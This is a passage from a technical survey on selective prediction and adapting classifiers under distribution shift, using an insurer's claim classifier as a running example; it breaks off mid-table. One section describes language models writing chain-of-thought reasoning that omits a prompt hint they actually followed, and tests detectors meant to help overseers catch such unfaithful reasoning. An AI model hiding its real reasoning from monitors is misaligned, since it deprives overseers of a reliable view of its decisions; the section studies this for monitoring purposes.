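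Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, built such a system and give this example:

1. The question is who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, and the question-answering model replies "Ted Danson".
2. A language model combines them into the statement "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place."
3. The system finds the sentence that contains the answer. It describes a series in which Michael (Ted Danson) introduces the heroine to a utopia he designed.
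4. A second language model rewrites this sentence to make sense alone, replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". This is the decontextualization task that Mohri and colleagues studied.
5. The entailment classifier finds that the rewritten sentence does not support the statement, because it never identifies Michael as the bad guy. The system rejects the answer.

The same check works for a class label. Suppose a broker writes "EOW kitchen, PH on hol", meaning water escaped in the kitchen while the policyholder was on holiday, and the base classifier predicts "travel". The hypothesis could be "This claim is for a loss suffered during a trip." An entailment classifier that can interpret the abbreviations should reject this hypothesis, but if they are unfamiliar to it too, it may make the same mistake as the base classifier. The insurer could also test a statement for each of the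 four classes, which would use the entailment classifier as a second claim classifier.

Chen and colleagues used language models from 2018 to 2020. Their question-answering model was trained on Natural Questions and tested on that dataset and four others. An entailment classifier trained only on standard entailment data rejected 78.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. But it was a worse general confidence score than the question-answering model's own probability. Training the classifier on about 190,000 examples converted from Natural Questions made it roughly as good.

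The gain came from combining the two scores:

confidence = logistic(w₁ × answer probability + w₂ × entailment probability)

Chen and colleagues fitted the two weights on 100 examples, which is enough because the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights. With equal weights, an answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below one with 0.7 and 0.8, although it would rank first by answer probability alone.

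When the system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its average word-overlap score against the reference answers rose from 81.6 to 87.1. Kamath and colleagues' rejector, trained on the same source data, did about as well as the answer probability alone. The insurer could fit two weights on its labelled summaries in the same way, and it could use a ready-made entailment classifier, although that kind was weaker in these tests.

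### Support and truth

An entailment classifier can reject a correct answer because the passage does not support it. Chen and colleagues read 300 of their classifier's apparent errors, 100 from each of three datasets, and found 42 such cases in TriviaQA and 23 in Natural Questions. In one, the passage named John von Neumann as the author of a paper on a computer design, and the model gave his name when asked who developed the central processing unit. Only 2 of the errors from SQuAD 2.0 were of this kind, because its annotators wrote their questions about a given passage.

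In another 31 cases across the three datasets, the support was in the document but outside the sentence given to the classifier. Using the whole document as the premise improved results on some datasets but worsened them on average, because documents are much longer than the premises the classifier was trained on.

Text can also support a false answer. If a broker writes "luggage stolen" in the summary when the thief took a car, the summary supports the label "travel", although the claim belongs under "motor". An entailment check can't catch this error because it uses only the summary.

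Whether to reject a correct but unsupported answer depends on how the answer will be used. If the insurer only needs claims to reach the right department, rejecting such an answer gives a clerk unnecessary work. But if staff must be able to justify each decision from the file, an unsupported answer is a failure even when it is correct. The insurer has to decide this before it marks its calibration set, because the marks determine what the rejector learns.

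### Comparing an answer with a reference

Entailment can also help mark answers. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) count a written answer as correct if the reference answer follows from it. For example, a model answered a question about Draco Malfoy with "Tom Felton", but the reference names the actor as Thomas Andrew Felton, so an exact comparison would mark the answer wrong.

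People judged some of the answers, and an entailment classifier marked the rest. The classifier makes mistakes, so the method corrects for them:

error rate = share marked wrong − share marked wrong but right + share marked right but wrong

Suppose the classifier marks 250 of 1,000 accepted answers wrong, but 80 of these are right, and 30 of the answers it marked right are wrong. The error rate is then 25% − 8% + 3% = 20%. The 25% is estimated from a large sample without human judgments, and the 8% and 3% are estimated from answers that people judged. Lee and colleagues certify the error rate among accepted answers by allowing for chance in each of these estimates.

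They tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, both from 2023, with a limit of 25% errors and 98% confidence.

| Model | Coverage with all human judgments | Coverage with 75% of them plus the classifier's marks | Error rate in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.4% | 73.3% | 15.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | 29.6% | 31.7% | 6.9% |

The classifier's marks roughly made up for the missing quarter of the judgments. But the remaining 75% was still about 2,800 judgments for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 4,400 for Alpaca-7B, plus 10,000 unjudged answers. The error rates were also well below the limit, so the method rejected more answers than necessary.

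The method would not save the insurer any labels, because even the answers that nobody judged came with a reference answer, which for the insurer is the label. Once a summary has a label, checking the predicted class against that label takes no judgment. The method is useful when the output is free text, such as a letter to a policyholder. Its certificate also assumes that calibration examples and later inputs come from the same distribution, so a certificate based on judged replies to policyholders' letters would not cover replies to brokers.

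### Checking whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people who oversee a model can read it for signs of trouble. This helps only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that the stated steps produced the answer. A model may instead follow a hint in its prompt and write a justification that omits the hint. A faithfulness detector is a classifier that tries to identify such cases, and its input distribution shifts whenever the subject, the language or the model changes.

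*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, October 2026) tested five existing detectors and a new one, also called SIFT, on 14,996 pieces of reasoning generated from 750 questions. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so the faithfulness labels depend on constructed cases, such as planted hints, and on human audits. The SIFT detector measures how a model's activations change between layers and between steps. Its training penalises rules that work in only some settings, and it abstains on unfamiliar reasoning.

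Testing the detectors in another language lowered AUROC by 0.17 to 0.29 for the existing detectors and by 0.10 for SIFT, from 0.75 to 0.65. Paraphrasing and other changes that should not affect a detector's verdict reversed it in 25% to 31% of cases for the existing detectors and in 10% for SIFT.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of this instability comes from randomness in training the detectors, not from the shift. Their figures support this for only one detector. Its verdicts changed in 28% of cases, and retraining with a different random seed accounted for 23 of those 28 percentage points. For the other five detectors, including SIFT, retraining explains 30% or less of the instability, so the shift was the main cause.

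SIFT gave up much of its coverage for stability, returning a verdict on only 49% of the reasoning. Its error rate was 32% with no abstention, 28% at 65% coverage and 20% at 45% coverage. The certificate, which is only approximate for finite samples, bounded the error rate below 25% at 50% coverage. An overseer would have to read half of the reasoning without help, and could expect up to a quarter of the verdicts on the other half to be wrong.

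Averaging several separately trained copies of an existing detector is simpler than SIFT and did about as well. At 70% coverage, the averaged detector had a combined score for stability and sensitivity of 0.62, and SIFT's 0.64 was not significantly better. Mohammad and colleagues also report overall scores of 0.71 for the averaged detector and 0.72 for SIFT. By their definition, the overall score cannot exceed coverage, which was 49% for SIFT in this case, so the 0.72 does not fit.

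SIFT also transferred poorly between models. When it was trained on one open-weight model's reasoning and tested on another's, its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 when it was trained and tested on the same model. The rejectors of Kapoor and colleagues, which did transfer between models, use the text of an answer rather than the activations of the model that wrote it. An overseer who relies on activations would probably need new labels for each model.

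## Finetuning the classifier on a few target examples

Finetuning can raise the base classifier's accuracy on brokers' summaries above 80%, whereas a rejector leaves it unchanged. Suppose the insurer again trains on 350 summaries and holds back 150. It has to decide which weights to change, whether to keep training on policyholders' letters, and when to stop.

### Changing the last layer or all the weights

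For a four-class classifier the size of BERT, the options differ enormously in how many numbers they train:

| What changes | Numbers to train |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 3,076 |
| LayerNorm scales and shifts | about 38,000 |
| LoRA of rank 8 on two matrices per layer | about 295,000 |
| One of the 12 layers | about 7 million |
| Everything | about 110 million |

LayerNorm standardises a layer's activations, then multiplies them by learned scales and adds learned shifts. Even the smallest finetuning option adjusts far more parameters than the insurer has examples, so finetuning depends on the pretrained weights already being nearly right.

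Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the first and last rows of the table. They trained image classifiers on one distribution and tested them on others, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy over six training distributions and ten shifted ones.

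| Weights changed | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The insurer would face this second shift if it finetuned on summaries from three brokers and then received claims from a fourth.

A small example illustrates the explanation, which they call feature distortion. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found good features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the last layer starts at v = 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Training v alone gives v = 2, which is right for all inputs. Training all the parameters by small gradient steps gives v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60, which fits the training examples because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But b₂ is still 1 because x₂ was always 0, and v, which has adjusted to the larger b₁, is now too small for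 it. For the input (0, 1), the model therefore outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

Stopping training earlier did not make finetuning all the weights as accurate as finetuning only the last layer. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, finetuning all the weights reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the last layer alone.

The result applies only partly to the insurer, because the training sets had at least 20,000 examples and each last layer started from random values. In the theorem, the guaranteed error shrinks as the starting last layer gets closer to the ideal one, and the insurer's classifier already has a last layer trained for the same four classes. Adding a class for pets would require new weights, and the problem would return. Training the last layer first is also unreliable with very few examples. *Exploiting Layer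 Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) dropped this method from tests with 1 to 20 pathology images per class because it had performed consistently poorly on other images, particularly when there were few examples.

### Changing one part of the network

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) finetuned one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. Their finetuning examples came from the target distribution, as the insurer's do.

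| Shift | No finetuning | All weights | Best part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| New kinds of object within each class (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
| Class labels swapped (CIFAR-Flip) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.6% | Input embedding |
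| Satellite images from other years and regions (FMoW) | 35.5% | 38.9% | 44.9% | Last three blocks |

The best layer to finetune depends on the shift. Consider a two-layer network that computes v·φ(Bx), where φ sets negative numbers to zero. If the shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly, but there may be no change to v that does. If the shift instead multiplies every correct output by t, multiplying v by t corrects for it, but changing B may not.

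By this reasoning, brokers' abbreviations call for tuning the early layers, and moving burst pipes to another department calls for tuning the last one. But this is an analogy from images, and the gains may be hard to measure with few labels. Lee and colleagues found that tuning early layers helped on corrupted photographs with as little as one image per class, but they used additional labelled target images to choose the learning rate and stopping point. An accuracy of 85% on the insurer's 150 held-out summaries has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the insurer could not reliably identify a block that performs two or three points better.

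They also tried choosing layers automatically. Their best rule gives a layer a higher learning rate when its gradient is large relative to its weights. It matched or beat finetuning all the weights on seven datasets, but mostly did worse than finetuning the best single block. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such rules. Its researchers had used gradients and similar diagnostics to choose three of seven layer groups to retrain, and the choice seemed to work. They then tried all 35 combinations on the same image classifier and found that the diagnostics' apparent success did not hold up. All the outcomes were within about 0.2 percentage points of no change.

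Work on very small medical samples confirms that no one option wins everywhere. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, adapted models of heart and other bedside signals to a new intensive care unit with 64 labelled patients per task. Their candidates included a new last layer, partial finetuning, LoRA and full finetuning. The method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled patients into folds, train each candidate on all folds but one, and predict the patients left out.
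2. Give each candidate a weight, based on these predictions and on how similar the old and new tasks and patients are.
3. Estimate a reliability ρ between 0 and 1 from the number of patients who had the outcome and from how stable the ranking is when one of them is removed.
4. Predict with ρ × the weighted combination + (1 − ρ) × a default chosen in advance.

The method's average AUROC across six tasks was 0.701, against 0.656 for the best alternative. Wang and colleagues developed the method on this dataset, which gives it an advantage, and in four of the six tasks the combination used patients' records as well as their signals. The default is the part worth copying, so the insurer could choose LoRA in advance and switch only if the folds clearly favour something else.

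Unlabelled summaries can also help. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses models that are first adapted without target labels, then finetuned with labels only along the few directions in which the target differs from the source. The fewer these directions are, the less has to be learned from the labels. Finding them requires unlabelled target inputs, and the insurer has many.

### Mixing in source data

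A model finetuned only on summaries may get worse at letters, which is known as *forgetting*. The insurer could avoid some of the harm by keeping the old model for letters. But forgetting can also make the model worse at summaries, because a rare kind of claim may appear in thousands of letters but in none of the 350 summaries.

The usual remedy is to train on both:

loss = average loss on target labels + λ × average loss on source data

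Taking the two averages separately matters because the summaries would make up 0.35% of the training data in a simple pool of 350 summaries and 100,000 letters.

For language models trained to predict the next word, very little old data is enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, finetuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They fitted this formula to the rise in loss on the original pretraining text:

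rise = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

D is the amount of finetuning text, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. Mixing in 1% pretraining text therefore has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger, and cuts the first term by about 75%.

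Finetuning on old data along with the new can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing generic text into finetuning helped a model with 150 million parameters as much as multiplying the amount of target text by up to 1.87. With 8-billion-parameter models, it raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

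A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting but requires more training steps. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. A high learning rate caused forgetting unless they mixed English into the Spanish data. Training on 350 summaries takes little computing time, so the insurer can take both precautions.

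### Confident errors and when to stop

Finetuning usually minimises the same loss as temperature scaling, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. This loss keeps falling as p rises, even after the classifier labels every training example correctly. It is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99. Further training therefore keeps raising the probabilities, and it can also make the classifier more confident in wrong predictions on new inputs.

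*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) tracked test accuracy and confidence while finetuning Llama3-8B, a 2024 language model, on multiple-choice science questions. When the training questions covered facts the model already knew, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. When they covered facts it didn't know, accuracy and confidence rose together. The insurer's classifier already gets about 280 of its 350 training summaries right, so training on most of them may raise its confidence more than its accuracy.

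Finetuning can substantially worsen a model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its stated confidence and whether it was right. In one test in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary finetuning worsened the score by 14.7 points. Adapting the learning rate to the loss reduced this to 9.1 points.

The ranking of predictions by confidence is also unstable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the quality of this ranking after each of ten passes through the training data, on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Quality fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. It also varied with the random seed, and the best confidence score changed with the number of passes.

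The insurer should therefore measure the area under the risk-coverage curve on held-out summaries after each pass, and stop when it no longer improves, even if accuracy is still improving. But 150 summaries contain perhaps 20 errors, so the pass that scores best will do so partly by chance. Averaging the predictions from several passes avoids having to pick one.

### Uncertain or varied examples

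So far the 500 summaries have been drawn at random. *Active learning* instead uses the model's outputs to choose which inputs people label. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) combined it with rejection in *ASPEST* and found that the two common ways of choosing inputs fail in different ways.

One way is to label the inputs with the smallest margin between the two most probable classes. These lie near the classifier's decision boundary, so their labels move it efficiently. But if the classifier wrongly gives "EOW kitchen, PH on hol" a 99% probability of being a travel claim, that summary is never selected for labelling, and finetuning on the others tends to make the classifier even more confident in the wrong answer. The other way is to label inputs that differ as much as possible from one another. Few of these lie near the boundary, so finetuning barely moves it and accuracy remains low.

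They measured both effects on a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and applied to photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with 100 labels. The third column gives the share of misclassified inputs that had a confidence of 1. The last column gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is 100% minus the area under the risk-coverage curve, so larger is better.

| How the labels were chosen | Accuracy | Wrong with confidence 1 | Area |
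|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 58.1% | 13.2% | 76.8% |
| Highest entropy | 45.8% | 36.8% | 65.9% |
| Most varied | 32.7% | 0.04% | 48.8% |
| ASPEST | 71.8% | 0.1% | 88.8% |

A random choice gave an area of 74.1%, better than two of the three deliberate ones.

### How ASPEST works

ASPEST chooses uncertain inputs and tries to prevent the overconfidence by other means. It starts with five copies of the base classifier and a pool of unlabelled target inputs. Each copy first trains for 1,000 more steps on source data, in a different random order. At regular intervals the program records every copy's class probabilities for every input in the pool, and keeps a running average P of all these records. With a budget of 500 labels, it then runs ten rounds of 50:

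1. **Select.** People label the 50 inputs with the smallest margin between the two highest probabilities in P.
2. **Finetune.** P is reset, and each copy trains on all target labels so far and on source data, using the joint loss from above with λ = 1. Every five passes, its probabilities go into the new P.
3. **Self-train.** The program takes pool inputs whose highest probability in P is at least 0.9 but below 1, and draws a random subset of at most a tenth of the pool. Each copy trains to reproduce P on them, again together with source data. Its probabilities continue to go into P.

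If f(k) is a copy's probability for class k, the two losses for a single example are:

- finetuning on a label y: −log f(y)
- self-training on P: Σ_k P_k log(P_k / f(k))

The second is smallest when f equals P. If P gives "motor" 0.92, training pulls each copy towards 0.92, whereas a hard label of "motor" would pull it towards 1. At the end, the prediction is the class with the highest probability in P, and that probability is the confidence score.

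This method averages predictions, not weights, and deliberately includes early stages of training because later predictions can be overconfident. When Chen and colleagues finetuned one model on 100 labels for 200 passes, its median confidence rose on wrong predictions as well as right ones. If three stages give a wrong class probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99, the average is about 0.80, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects the prediction, although it would accept the last stage's prediction on its own.

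### Results on digits, clip art and reviews

The digit classifier had 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits and 24.7% on house numbers. After training on 1,000 labelled house numbers, ASPEST could accept 94.9% of the 26,032 house-number images with at least 90% accuracy on those it accepted. People handled the other 1,325, which were the 1,000 labelled for training and about 325 that ASPEST rejected.

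Most of this came from better accuracy. ASPEST classified 89.2% of the remaining unlabeled images correctly, so it could reach 90% accuracy while still accepting 98.7% of them. Five finetuned copies with labels chosen by margin, but without the other parts of the method, accepted 92.8%, and a single copy accepted 82.2%.

The next table covers two harder shifts. In DomainNet, a classifier trained on photographs of 345 kinds of object is tested on clip art. In Amazon Review, a classifier that predicts star ratings is tested on text from new reviewers. The figures are coverage at 80% accuracy.

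| Method | Labels | DomainNet | Amazon Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 21.5% | 26.8% |
| Five models | 0 | 26.2% | 35.8% |
| One model, random labels | 500 | 25.6% | 13.7% |
| One model, smallest margin | 500 | 26.3% | 14.5% |
| Five models, random labels | 500 | 30.8% | 34.4% |
| Five models, smallest margin | 500 | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| ASPEST | 500 | 37.4% | 38.4% |

On the reviews, finetuning a single model on 500 labels roughly halved its coverage, although results varied widely between runs. Five models with no target labels did better than five models finetuned on 500, and ASPEST gained less than three points over them. Choosing which examples to label by margin instead of at random made little difference on either dataset. An insurer that finetunes one copy of its classifier on 500 summaries and measures only accuracy could miss a similar drop in coverage, so it should keep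 the old weights. The review test trained only a smaller network on the output of a frozen language model, so it is weak evidence about finetuning a language model itself.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The figures are areas under the accuracy-coverage curve.

| Version | Digits, 100 labels | DomainNet, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% | 71.6% |
| No self-training | 78.1% | 69.6% |
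| No averaging over stages of training | 83.8% | 69.9% |
| Neither | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| No source data while finetuning | 84.5% | 68.6% |
| All labels chosen in one round | 62.5% | 69.4% |

On the digits, averaging over stages did not help by itself, but it added five points when self-training used the averages. Source data mattered most when there were few labels, and with 500 labels on the digits, leaving it out made no real difference. Choosing all the images for labeling in one round worked very badly on the digits, because the first P came from a classifier with 25% accuracy and was a poor guide to which images were informative. The insurer's classifier is a better guide because it has 80% accuracy, but the insurer's staff should still label in several rounds.

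### The pool and later inputs

ASPEST is tested on the same pool of inputs from which it chooses examples to label. The labelled inputs don't count towards the scores, but the method trains on many of the others through self-training, and it computes P only for inputs in the pool. This suits an insurer with a backlog of 20,000 summaries to clear. To classify next month's summaries, the insurer would have to save the models from every recorded stage and run each of them, or use fewer and accept a worse average. The coverage figures also use the best threshold found with the test labels. The insurer needs a separate random sample to set its own threshold, because ASPEST picks hard summaries to label.

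Later summaries may also differ from the pool. Nishikawa-Toomey and Kirsch (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, show that standard active learning can fail when the inputs in use come from a different distribution than those offered for labelling. They propose choosing which inputs to label so that the model does well on each subgroup, which for the insurer could mean each broker. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) examined a change in class frequencies, using models that mark defects in images. The change lowered the scores of all the selection methods, very slightly when defects were more common in use than in the pool and by a lot when they were much rarer. The order of the methods stayed the same, so ASPEST may keep its lead over other methods under such a shift even where its coverage falls.

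## Comparing rejection, finetuning and training from scratch on the same labels

The insurer can use its 500 labels to train a rejector, finetune the base classifier or train a new classifier. The base classifier's accuracy limits how many predictions any rejector can accept, which already rules out some of these options.

### The ceiling on coverage

As noted earlier, the base classifier's accuracy a and the selective-risk limit r cap a rejector's coverage C, because at least (1 − r)C of all inputs must be both accepted and right:

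C ≤ a / (1 − r)

With a = 50% and r = 10%, the limit is 0.5/0.9 = 55.6%. Out of 1,000 inputs, a perfect rejector would accept the 500 correct predictions and 55 wrong ones, and send the other 445 to a clerk. Each point of accuracy that finetuning adds raises the limit by 1.11 points. At 70% accuracy the limit is 77.8%, and at 90% the classifier needs no rejector. If a finetuned model can accept more than 55.6% of inputs at a 10% risk, no rejector for the original model can match it.

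Real rejectors stay well below the ceiling. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who credit the ceiling to Chow, calculate it for 2,326 answers to mathematics problems, 95.7% of them correct. With a risk limit of 1.5%, a rejector could accept at most 97.2% of the answers. Their system, PriceCheck, solves each problem several more times and accepts an answer when enough of the new solutions agree with it. It accepted 76.1% of answers on average. Part of the shortfall comes from the safety margin needed to certify a risk limit.

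Finetuning can improve the ranking as well as the accuracy, whereas a rejector can improve only the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot point out that when a classifier's probabilities move closer to the true ones, it makes fewer errors and its MaxProb tends to rank the remaining errors better.

### The exception for two classes

With two classes, if a prediction is wrong, the other class is right. The program can therefore return the other class whenever the rejector gives a prediction less than a 50% chance of being right. With a perfect rejector, a base classifier that is right half the time would then reach 100% accuracy at full coverage. The ceiling no longer applies because the rejector has become a new classifier that uses the base classifier's output as a feature.

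For the same reason, marking a two-class prediction right or wrong gives as much information as labelling the input. With the insurer's four classes, a prediction marked wrong still leaves three possible labels. The program could switch to the second most probable class, but a rejector trained only on right and wrong marks has not learned when that class is correct.

### Three uses of 500 labels in 2021

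*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) includes an early comparison of all three options. Its models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the scores are outdated, but the reasons for the differences still apply.

Their rejector uses explanations of the base model's predictions, which it can obtain without access to the weights:

1. Hide different subsets of the words in an input, run the base model on each version, and record how its output changes.
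2. Fit a linear function to these outputs, g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient φᵢ is the word's *attribution*, an estimate of how much it contributed to the prediction.
3. Add up the attributions for each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question or verbs in the passage.
4. Train a random forest on these totals and some simpler features to predict whether the base model was right.

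LIME and SHAP both carry out the first two steps, but they differ in how much weight the linear fit gives to each partly hidden version. SHAP gives high weight to versions with few visible words, which often make no sense as questions, and it did slightly worse than LIME on all three question-answering datasets.

The insurer's classifier labels the summary "EOW kitchen, PH on hol" as "travel". If "hol" has nearly all the attribution and "kitchen" has almost none, the classifier has barely used the word that identifies the loss. A rejector could learn to reject such predictions.

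Ye and Durrett tested five pairs of source and target datasets. They applied a model trained on SQuAD to the question-answering datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SQuAD-Adv, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. They applied a model trained on the entailment dataset MNLI to two datasets with two classes each, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing). They trained each rejector on 500 target examples and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

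The next table compares confidence scores for the unchanged SQuAD model. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. The figures are areas under the curve of F1 against coverage, in percent, so higher is better.

| Confidence score | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Rejector with Kamath and colleagues' features | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
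| The same, plus word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Explanations helped most on SQuAD-Adv, where every passage contains the same kind of trap. They added 1.1 and 1.6 points on the two more natural datasets. They also require running the base model many times for each input, which is expensive if a vendor charges per query.

Ye and Durrett compared the rejector with finetuning on the same number of labels. They finetuned the SQuAD or MNLI model on 500 target examples, and separately finetuned a plain RoBERTa with no earlier training on either task. They used MaxProb as the confidence score for both. The last two columns give accuracy at full coverage, where the rejector reverses the predictions it classifies as wrong.

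| Method | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Rejector with LIME | 82.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.9% | 73.6% |
| Finetuned task model | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa without task training | 41.1 | 37.6 | 67.0 | 81.2% | 79.8% |

The paper gives the rejector's area on SQuAD-Adv as 83.9 in its main results and 82.9 in this comparison. The lower figure may be a copying error, since it matches the SHAP version's, but the order of the methods is the same with either figure.

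### Why the order changes

On the question-answering datasets, the best choice depended on how much finetuning improved the answers. Finetuning raised the average F1 by 16.3 points on SQuAD-Adv and 4.5 points on HotpotQA, and the finetuned model did best on both. On TriviaQA it raised F1 by only 1.9 points, from 62.1 to 64.0. There was less to gain, since a model trained on the full TriviaQA training set reached only 68.1. The rejector led on TriviaQA by 1.1 points, but Ye and Durrett do not report how much the finetuned model's area varied between splits, so this is close to a tie.

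Plain RoBERTa failed on these datasets, with an F1 of 34.8 on TriviaQA, because it had only 500 examples from which to learn how to find an answer in a passage. The SQuAD model had learned this skill from a large dataset and kept much of it under the shift.

The two-class tasks were easier to learn, and the MNLI model was little use on them. Its 50.5% accuracy on QNLI is about chance, and its 57.2% on MRPC is below the 65% from always choosing the more common class. Finetuning it worked no better than starting from plain RoBERTa. The rejector raised QNLI accuracy to about 75%, mostly by using features of the text. It reached 56.7% with only the model's class probabilities and 74.0% with word types and other simple features added, and explanations added one more point. The rejector was therefore working as a new classifier, with weaker features than RoBERTa's own.

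Like QNLI, the insurer's task is a choice among a few classes, but the insurer's base classifier is right 80% of the time. Finetuning it should therefore be at least as good a start as training a new model. Ye and Durrett did not test a rejector on top of a finetuned model, which would have required splitting the 500 labels between finetuning and training the rejector.

### New classifiers against recent decision models

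The same dependence on the task appears with models from 2026. A *typed decision model* takes an input and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without any training on the task. Jev, released in September 2026, is a commercial example that customers use through an interface, as the insurer might use a vendor's classifier.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many task labels a model must be trained on to become more accurate than Jev. DeBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech, a task where Jev's probabilities were also badly calibrated. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests with 150 possible intents, DeBERTa did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

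Finetuning an open model was more dependable. On all five datasets, Qwen3.5-4B finetuned using LoRA with 500 labels beat both the original model and a ready-made decision model built from it. The test was easier than full classification because the systems chose among 3 to 22 options that always included the right one.

An even simpler classifier trained from scratch can be hard to beat. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) compared finetuned decision models with a logistic regression on word and character counts, using up to 587 labelled emails from one inbox. One task was to identify the type of message, and three others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the email needed a reply. The table gives results with all 587 labels.

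| Measurement | Logistic regression | Finetuned, 0.8 billion parameters | Finetuned, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on message type | 73.3% | 74.1% | 76.7% |
| F1 on message type, all classes counted equally | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.581 |
| Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions | 93.1% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Time per question | 0.7 ms | 306 ms | 1,681 ms |

The test set had only 135 emails, so the differences in accuracy on message type are well within what chance could produce. The larger model's higher F1 reflects better recognition of the smaller classes. The logistic regression never predicted the two rarest classes, which had seven and eight training examples, but the test set contained only three emails from those classes. The owner wrote the labels while looking at a model's suggestions, which may have influenced the labels.

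Training a logistic regression takes the insurer almost no effort, so it is a useful baseline for methods that take more work. If it matches the base classifier on held-out summaries, the base classifier's earlier training adds little. Neither study trained a rejector on the same labels.

### Labels from the target or from another setting

The 500 labels may come from a related setting instead of the one where the classifier will be used. In the BERT test described earlier, using such labels reversed the ranking of rejection and finetuning. The table gives the areas under the risk-coverage curve that Kamath and colleagues measured. Lower values are better.

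| Use of the 2,000 extra questions | From another new dataset | From the target dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Train a rejector | 0.1847 | 0.1787 |
| Train BERT further and use MaxProb | 0.1961 | 0.1635 |

Switching to target questions improved the rejector's area by 0.006 and BERT's by 0.033. The effect on BERT's accuracy explains the difference. Without extra questions, BERT answered an average of 39% of the questions in the five unfamiliar datasets correctly. Training it on 2,000 questions from another unfamiliar dataset raised this to 41%, and using 2,000 from the same dataset raised it to 53%. Much of the last gain came from SearchQA, where accuracy rose from 18% to 60%. On TriviaQA, training on 2,000 of its own questions raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which is consistent with Ye and Durrett's result on that dataset.

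Signs that a model's answer is wrong transfer between datasets more easily than the ability to answer correctly. BERT's confidence can be low for similar reasons on two kinds of question, even if training it to answer one kind does not help it answer the other.

The rejector's advantage with outside labels was smaller when both methods used probabilities averaged over repeated runs. At 80% accuracy, coverage was 60.0% for the rejector and 59.6% for the further-trained BERT. The difference was larger at 90% accuracy, where coverage was 35.0% for the rejector and 30.4% for BERT.

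Ye and Durrett also trained on one target dataset and tested on another. The results are again areas under the coverage-F1 curve, so higher is better.

| Labels from | Tested on | No training, MaxProb | Finetuned task model | Rejector with LIME |
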